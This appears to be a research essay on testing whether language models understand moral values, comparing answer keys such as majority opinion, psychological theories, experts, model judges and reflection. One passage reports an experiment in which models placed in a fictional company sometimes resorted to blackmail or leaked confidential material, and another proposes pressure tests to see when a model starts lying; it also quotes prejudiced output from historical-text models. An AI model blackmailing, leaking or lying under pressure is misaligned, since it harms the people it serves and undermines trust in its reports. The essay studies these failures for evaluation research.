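Costa and Vicente, in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that the training that causes emergent misalignment damages a model's ability to simulate different characters and keep them consistent. They measure this by how much the model's answers to the Moral Foundations Questionnaire vary between characters and within one character. If they are right, emergent misalignment is partly a loss of ability, which makes it a weaker example of a model knowing what people value but not acting on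 it.

To decide between these explanations, researchers could ask a model to judge other people's conduct before and after the narrow training. If it began to recommend hitmen but still condemned a man who hired one, it would clearly still know what people value but no longer act on it. If its verdicts also got worse, the training would have damaged either its judgement or its willingness to report it, and probing for approval could then help to show which.

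### From correct verdicts to good conduct

A model that passes a test of understanding may still behave in almost any way. Let *r* be the chance that it recognises which option is wrong, *a* the chance that it then avoids that option, and *g* the chance that it avoids the option by luck when it doesn't recognise it. The chance of good conduct is

*P* = *ra* + (1 − *r*)*g*

A model might do very well on a test, with *r* = 0.98. With *g* = 0.5, it behaves well 99% of the time if it always acts on what it recognises (*a* = 1), but only about 21% of the time if it does so a fifth of the time (*a* = 0.2). The test doesn't measure *a*, so the score is the same in both cases.

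*Agentic Large Language Models* describes a 2025 experiment by Lynch and colleagues that shows this is a practical problem. They placed models from several developers in a fictional company and gave them harmless business goals, access to sensitive information and the ability to send emails. They then created a conflict, for instance by having the company change direction. Models from every developer sometimes resorted to blackmail or leaked confidential material, although they did well on ordinary tests of safety and judgement.

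Passing a test of understanding still has some value. If a model passes but behaves badly in similar cases, ignorance is unlikely to be the reason, so developers would know to work on its dispositions rather than its concepts. Passing also supports the modest use Barnett had in mind, asking a model to judge plans, provided that the model answers honestly and nobody searches through millions of plans for one it overrates.

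To predict how a model will act, researchers would have to test its judgements and its choices on the same facts. In one conversation, the model could judge a human salesman who denies that a car has been in a crash. In another, it could sell the same car to a customer itself. The researchers could then raise the pressure step by step, from no sales target to an order to sell no matter what, and record when the model starts to lie. A model that condemned the salesman every time but lied as soon as it had a target would have passed only the test of understanding.

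With an open model, researchers could also record activations while it writes its reply. Suppose they had a probe for approval, validated on cases where approval and choice differ. If the probe gave the lie a low score, that would be evidence that the model represented the lie as wrong while telling it. They could then remove the approval direction in the version of the test without a sales target, where the model normally tells the truth. If the model began to lie, its honesty there would depend on representing what people approve of. If it stayed honest, they would have to look for another cause, such as a general habit of answering factual questions correctly.

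## What would count as a correct understanding of values

Almost everyone agrees that a car salesman shouldn't lie about a crash he knows the car was in, so a test can safely mark a model wrong for approving of the lie. Harder questions, such as whether grown children should obey their parents, also need an answer key, and the same model can pass with one key and fail with another. Researchers have based the key on majority opinion, psychological theories, experts and other models. The key could also come from philosophy, as either what people would endorse on reflection or the true moral theory, if there is one.

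### Majority judgement

The best argument for using majority opinion is that individual mistakes tend to cancel out. If three people judge a case independently and each has an 80% chance of being right, the chance that their majority is right is

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 ≈ 0.90

But if a common prejudice leaves each person with only a 40% chance of answering a question correctly, the same formula gives the majority a 35% chance, and asking more people lowers it further.

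Majority verdicts also leave out people's reasons. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, had three people and seven models judge each of 500 cases from the ETHICS dataset. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority in 88% to 89% of cases, about as often as two people matched each other.

For everyday wrongs, people and models also chose their reasons from a list of ten, such as harm or a broken promise. The overlap between two sets of reasons is the number of reasons in both sets divided by the number in at least one. It averaged 0.69 between the three leading models, 0.42 between people, and 0.35 between people and models. People's reasons overlapped only slightly less with models' reasons than with other people's, but the leading models' reasons overlapped much more with one another's.

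In one case, a driver says he needn't pay cash at a toll booth because he stole the car. All three people and every model rejected the excuse. Two of the people classified it as irrelevant, since the theft has no bearing on how to pay a toll, while every model classified it as morally wrong. An answer key based on the majority verdict gives both answers full marks because both reject the excuse, although only people identified why it fails.

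### A model trained only on texts from 1800

Suppose a model has read only texts from 1800 and answers every moral question as most people in that society would have. If most of them accepted slavery, its answers will too. The model would get full marks on a test scored against the majority view of 1800 but fail one scored against today's, even though it has learned its society's views as well as a modern model might learn ours.

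Researchers have built models somewhat like this. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.5 with Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on English texts published before about 1930. Both models completed twelve sentences adapted from old opinion surveys, and their completions took opposite sides on ten of them. Talkie's completion about interracial marriage described it as "unsuccessful" on the grounds that racial differences are hostile to harmony. The researchers had picked controversial subjects, so the figure doesn't show how far moral views have changed in general.

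It is hard to show that such a model matches its contemporaries. Talkie agreed with the oldest available poll on five of eight questions, but those polls are more recent than its texts, and opinion may have changed in between. Surviving texts also overrepresent people who could write and publish.

*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained on Polish texts from before 1918. When given a heading about "the Jewish question", the models continued it with antisemitic newspaper prose, which the paper takes as evidence that they had learned their material without sanitising it. That standard is sensible for historical research, but a fairness test that used it would give prejudiced output a better score.

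A test can find fault with a model trained on old text without relying on modern opinion. People who talked with Talkie often pointed out that its answers supported equality in the abstract but judged particular groups differently. Unless a model's answers give a relevant difference between the groups, its verdicts conflict with its own principle. Opponents of slavery could already make this kind of argument in 1800.

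Probing could help to locate the fault. talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, the model's release page, also offers a modern counterpart with the same architecture and amount of training computation. Researchers could train a fairness probe in each model on uncontroversial cases, such as a merchant using false weights, and test it on cases where the victim belongs to a minority. If Talkie's probe scored those cases as unfair but Talkie still approved of the treatment, the model would be representing the unfairness without its verdict reflecting it. If the probe detected unfairness in other cases but not in those, that would suggest that Talkie's concept of fairness doesn't extend to everyone.

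### What a mismatch with a theory proves

Psychological theories make detailed predictions based on data from many countries, and researchers can use them as an answer key without deciding which moral views are right. For the same reason, researchers can't use them to detect moral mistakes. A slaveholder's values could fit Schwartz's circle perfectly, with power next to achievement and opposite to concern for strangers.

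Using a theory as a key also depends on three assumptions:

- the theory describes people correctly;
- a model that understands values has to arrange them as people do;
- the measured directions represent the values in question.

If a model doesn't match the theory, something is wrong, but the mismatch doesn't show what. For example, Yu and colleagues found that fairness was closer to authority than to care in some models. Those models may have confused fairness with obeying rules. But proportionality, one half of fairness in the revised theory, also correlates with authority in people's answers, so the models might be right about a distinction that the older theory missed.

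Authority raises a similar problem. In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) studied moral judgements of Reddit stories, which were mostly about families, and stories from a Chinese collection, which were mostly about institutions. They could predict models' verdicts better after splitting authority into duties to family and duties to society, a distinction they base on Confucian ethics.

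Suppose a model represents obedience to parents as (1, 0) and obedience to officials as (0, 1). A probe trained on family quarrels finds the first direction, and one trained on office disputes finds the second. The cosine between them is 0. Two people can accept this measurement and still disagree about whether the model is right. Someone who believes that authority is a single moral concern will say that the model has failed to connect two cases of the same thing, while someone who follows Li and colleagues will say that it has correctly kept two concerns apart.

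To settle this, researchers would have to ask people about the same stories and analyse their answers in the same way. Better predictions of models' verdicts aren't enough, because the theory is about people. If people who care about obeying parents don't especially care about obeying officials, the theory needs revising. If the two concerns go together in people but not in the model, the mismatch counts against the model, provided its directions were measured well. The same comparison would help interpret the missing grouping of moral foundations and give a fairer target for Schwartz's values than a perfect circle.

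### Experts, and models that disagree with them

Experts have had to defend their views against objections, and an answer key they write can cover reasoning without fixing the verdict. *MOREBENCH* takes this approach, and a second expert reviewed each list of criteria. The main difficulty is deciding whose expertise counts. Of the experts who took part in *MOREBENCH*, 83% came from the United States, Britain or Canada, and 74% were men. Other experts might have considered different points essential.

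Experts also miss considerations. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* compared experts' lists of considerations for 100 dilemmas with lists by eleven models. Counted separately for each model, the models listed 5,748 considerations that the experts had left out, while the experts listed 2,542 that the models had left out. The paper had chosen the dilemmas where the experts seemed to have most to add, which favoured them. More considerations don't necessarily make a better analysis, though, because some may be trivial.

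A fixed answer key works worst when a model gives a different answer for good reasons. In one of Machidon and colleagues' cases, a man says he deserves a customer's recommendation because he sold the customer a nice truck. All three people who judged the case found this reasonable, but the leading models didn't. One could argue that the customer has already paid for the truck and owes the seller nothing more. This argument is at least as good as the opposing one, that a favour should be returned, but the models' answer counts as wrong because the key follows the majority of people.

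To find out which argument is better, researchers could show both to new participants without saying who wrote them, and record who changes their mind. They should also include weak arguments that are equally long and fluent, since models can write persuasively for a bad position. If the strong argument changed people's minds but the weak ones didn't, that would be some evidence that the answer key was wrong.

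### When models write, label and check the test

Language models can rate thousands of cases cheaply, and on clear cases their ratings mostly match people's. But a test can become circular if one model writes the texts, another labels them and a third confirms the labels. Zhang and colleagues came close to this when they had GPT-4o write and score texts, then checked the results against three other models.

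Suppose two models each give the right yes-or-no label to 80% of stories. If their mistakes are independent, both are right on 64% of stories and both are wrong on 4%. When they agree, the label is right with probability

0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04) ≈ 0.94

If the second model repeats 80% of the first one's mistakes, both are right on 76% and both are wrong on 16%, so the probability is

0.76 / (0.76 + 0.16) ≈ 0.83

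The confirmation then adds only three percentage points to the reliability of a single model.

Real models often share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on a multiple-choice exam. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked wrong answers at random. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, which could raise the figure for people too. But the more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

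Kim and colleagues also tried using one model as the judge, with its answers as the key. This inflated the scores of weaker models, because the judge shared some of their mistakes, and lowered the scores of stronger models, because the judge marked their right answers wrong when its own were wrong. A model that had better moral judgement than the judge would lose marks in the same way.

Adding more checkers may not help much. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), 14 models checked a set of labels, and 26% of the invalid ones were missed by all 14. If the models had made mistakes independently, all 14 would have missed only about 2% (0.75¹⁴), even if each model had missed three quarters of the invalid labels. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found that automated graders from different vendors agreed with one another more than with human labels.

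Moral tests have the same weakness. Li and colleagues tested thirteen models and used five of them to rate how strongly each story involved each moral foundation. They took the median rating, which reduces the effect of one model's unusual ratings but not of a bias that most of the models share. The models' verdicts also showed a shared tendency, blaming the narrator in 40% of the Reddit stories on average, whereas the Reddit community blamed the narrator in 54%. A panel of these models would be more lenient than the community even if its members all agreed.

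Models do sometimes disagree sharply. MINT Lab describes a 2025 study in which Llama 2 blamed the writers of Reddit posts in 79% of cases, while Claude Haiku cleared them in 87%. Researchers can at least tell from such disagreement that some of the labels are doubtful, but they can't detect mistakes the models share this way. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) therefore recommends validating models' labels with people before relying on them. For moral tests, those people should also label cases on which all the models agree.

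### Reflection and moral truth

Another possible standard is what people would endorse if they knew the facts, had considered the arguments and had made their views consistent. Under this standard, a whole society could be wrong, so a model could be right even if it disagreed with everyone. But nobody can directly check what people would endorse under those conditions. People who start from different values, or hear the arguments in a different order, may also reach different conclusions.

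History offers a rough substitute. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) warn that matching AI to present-day values could entrench moral mistakes nobody has noticed yet. They trained versions of Llama 3 further on texts from each of nine centuries and summarised each version's values in 19 numbers. In one of their tests, an algorithm receives data on how values develop over the centuries and scores higher the closer it comes to the values of later centuries.

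A test that scores predictions against later opinion would have marked down support for slavery in 1800. But later values aren't always better. Scoring predictions made in 1850 against opinion in the 1920s would probably have rewarded some support for eugenics. The historical models are also imperfect, because Llama 3 was trained on modern texts before the historical ones.

The most straightforward standard for a correct understanding of values would be agreement with the true moral theory, but philosophers disagree about which theory is true and whether any is. *MOREBENCH* has a separate set of 150 cases in which models must reason within one of five theories, such as Kant's ethics or Bentham's utilitarianism. This tests whether a model can apply a theory, and the answer key doesn't depend on whether the theory is true.

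The table shows how each key would mark the model from 1800 when it defends slavery.

| Answer key | Mark |
|---|---|
| Majority in its own society | Right |
| Majority today | Wrong |
| Schwartz's circle | No mark, because the circle doesn't judge moral views |
| Experts | Depends on the experts, since some learned people of the time defended slavery |
| Ratings by a current model | Wrong, as long as the judge has learned today's view |
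| Reflection | Wrong, if informed and consistent people would have rejected slavery |
| True moral theory | Wrong, on any theory that gives every person equal standing |

### Questions on which cultures disagree

In one story used by Li and colleagues, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend, a recovering addict, unless she takes a paternity test. A model's verdict went against the parents when the story was in English and in their favour when it was translated into Chinese. If most English speakers and most Chinese speakers also disagreed about such a case, anyone basing an answer key on majority opinion would need to specify which group's majority they meant. Reflection might not settle the disagreement either, because each side could remain consistent while giving a different weight to family loyalty.

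Researchers could write a separate answer key for each culture, in line with Haas and colleagues' call for culture-specific tests. A model would then pass if it knew what people in each culture think. But it also has to answer users who don't mention their culture, and it may choose a standard for them without a good reason.

Li and colleagues tested this by separately varying the language of the story and the language the model had to reason in. For example, nine models judged English stories while reasoning in English or Chinese. Changing the reasoning language altered the share of narrators they blamed by 7.2 percentage points on average, about twice as much as changing the story's language (3.5 points). The people and events stay the same, so the reasoning language seems morally irrelevant.

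Switching languages changes a model's moral judgements but does not reliably bring them closer to those of the language's speakers. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) compared models' decisions in several languages with the moral values of native speakers and found only sparse and inconsistent connections. There is therefore only weak evidence that a model reasoning in Chinese is properly adopting Chinese values.

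Older models show how such skews can arise. *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* reports that a 2021 version of GPT-3 summarised Australia's firearm policy as a threat to liberty. MINT Lab reports a 2024 study in which ChatGPT and Llama 2 did no better than chance on a moral reasoning test in Hindi, and links this to how little Hindi text was available for training. Developers have long since replaced these models, so the findings don't measure the skew of current ones.

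The tests are also skewed towards Western views. Machidon and colleagues' five annotators had broadly Central European backgrounds. According to Snoswell and colleagues, almost all the theoretical frameworks behind existing moral tests come from Western philosophy and psychology. A model could do well on these tests because it shares that outlook.

### Reasonable answers instead of right ones

Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers that evaluated the moral competence of language models between 2020 and 2025. Of these, 52 compared the models' verdicts with a reference answer, usually from crowd workers or experts. Another 28 checked consistency, and 13 checked whether users could adjust a model's moral outlook. Only 10 assessed whether verdicts were reasonable, rather than whether they matched one particular answer. Some papers did more than one of these.

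One objection to reference answers is that reasonable people disagree about most complicated moral questions. Combining people's answers into a single key doesn't solve this, because different methods give different results and the combined answers can be inconsistent. Suppose three people judge a woman who missed her friend's wedding, and all agree that she did wrong if she had promised to come and the promise still applied, but not otherwise. The first thinks both conditions were met. The second thinks she promised but the promise no longer applied, and the third thinks she never promised but that a promise would still have applied. If the key follows the majority on each question, it will say that she promised, that the promise still applied, and that she did nothing wrong, which contradicts the rule all three accept.

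| | She had promised | The promise still applied | She did wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each person's answers are consistent, but the majority answers are not, so a model would have to contradict the principle that everyone accepts to get full marks on all three questions.

Snoswell and colleagues propose looking for the qualities that people in a diverse society expect of one another. A reasonable agent reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, gives adequate reasons for them, treats similar cases alike and makes only understandable mistakes. Others can then predict what it will do and cooperate with it, even if they disagree with some of its verdicts. None of the 69 papers in their survey tested whether a model's stated reasons were the actual basis for its verdict, so they also recommend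 testing this.

The proposal adds steerability, the ability to adopt a user's or community's moral outlook within the limits of common sense. A model advising a vegetarian household should be able to give more weight to animal suffering, but it should not approve of torture just because a user's moral code permits it. A test of steerability therefore has to include requests that the model should refuse, or it would reward a model that adopts every outlook it is given.

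One objection is that a test without fixed answers can't fail any model. A model that always favours one ethnic group could still apply its own standards consistently, defend its verdicts fluently and adjust to its user's outlook on every other subject. The test can fail this model only if somebody decides that favouring the group is outside the acceptable range.

Snoswell and colleagues partly accept this, since they allow that "extreme cases" may have a definite right answer. Their acceptable range is therefore a kind of answer key that rules out some answers and leaves the rest open. It is easier to defend than a key with one right answer per case, but researchers still have to decide where the range ends.

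### Clear cases and divided opinion

A middle course is to grade a model's verdicts only in clear cases, such as acts that are wrong under every serious moral theory and that people in very different societies condemn. MINT Lab describes MoralChoice, a 2023 collection of 1,367 scenarios that separates clear cases from ambiguous ones. Most models chose the commonsense action in clear cases and expressed uncertainty in ambiguous ones.

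Clear moral cases are useful for catching serious failures, such as a model favouring one ethnic group. They do little to rank good models, because nearly all of those will pass. The cases people consider clear can also change. In 1800, for example, many people would not have called slavery clearly wrong.

For contested cases, researchers can score a model against the whole distribution of human answers. Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, collected 51,776 human judgements about 1,618 dilemmas from Reddit. For each dilemma they asked the model as many times as people had answered, and calculated

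Δ = |share of people who found the act acceptable − share of the model's answers that did|

Models came close to people where nearly everyone agreed. On the most divisive dilemmas, the average gap for GPT models rose to about 0.34.

This increase could occur even if the models judged divisive cases well. A model that always gives the majority's verdict has a gap of 0.05 if 95% of people agree, and 0.5 if opinion is evenly split. The gap grows because the model gives the same answer each time, as most individual people would.

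The models' explanations drew on a narrower range of values than people's did. The models' ten most common values made up 82% of the values they mentioned, while people's ten most common values made up 35%. Autonomy alone made up 22% for the models and 5.5% for people. A model that explains nearly every dilemma in terms of autonomy and care may miss considerations that matter to many people, even if its verdicts are popular.

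Reproducing human disagreement would also be a strange way to give advice. If 60% of people find an act acceptable, a model that matches them will tell about 60% of users who did it that it was acceptable and the rest that it was wrong. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) accepts that other kinds of pluralism, such as steerability or Overton pluralism (presenting the range of reasonable views in a single answer), may suit other settings.

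A test could combine these ideas by asking a model to estimate how opinion divides and to give the best argument on each side. This would reward understanding the disagreement without requiring the model to answer at random. But the model from 1800 might also do well, by correctly reporting that most people around it accepted slavery and setting out the arguments for and against it. To mark the model wrong for siding with slavery's defenders, the test would still need a fixed answer about slavery.
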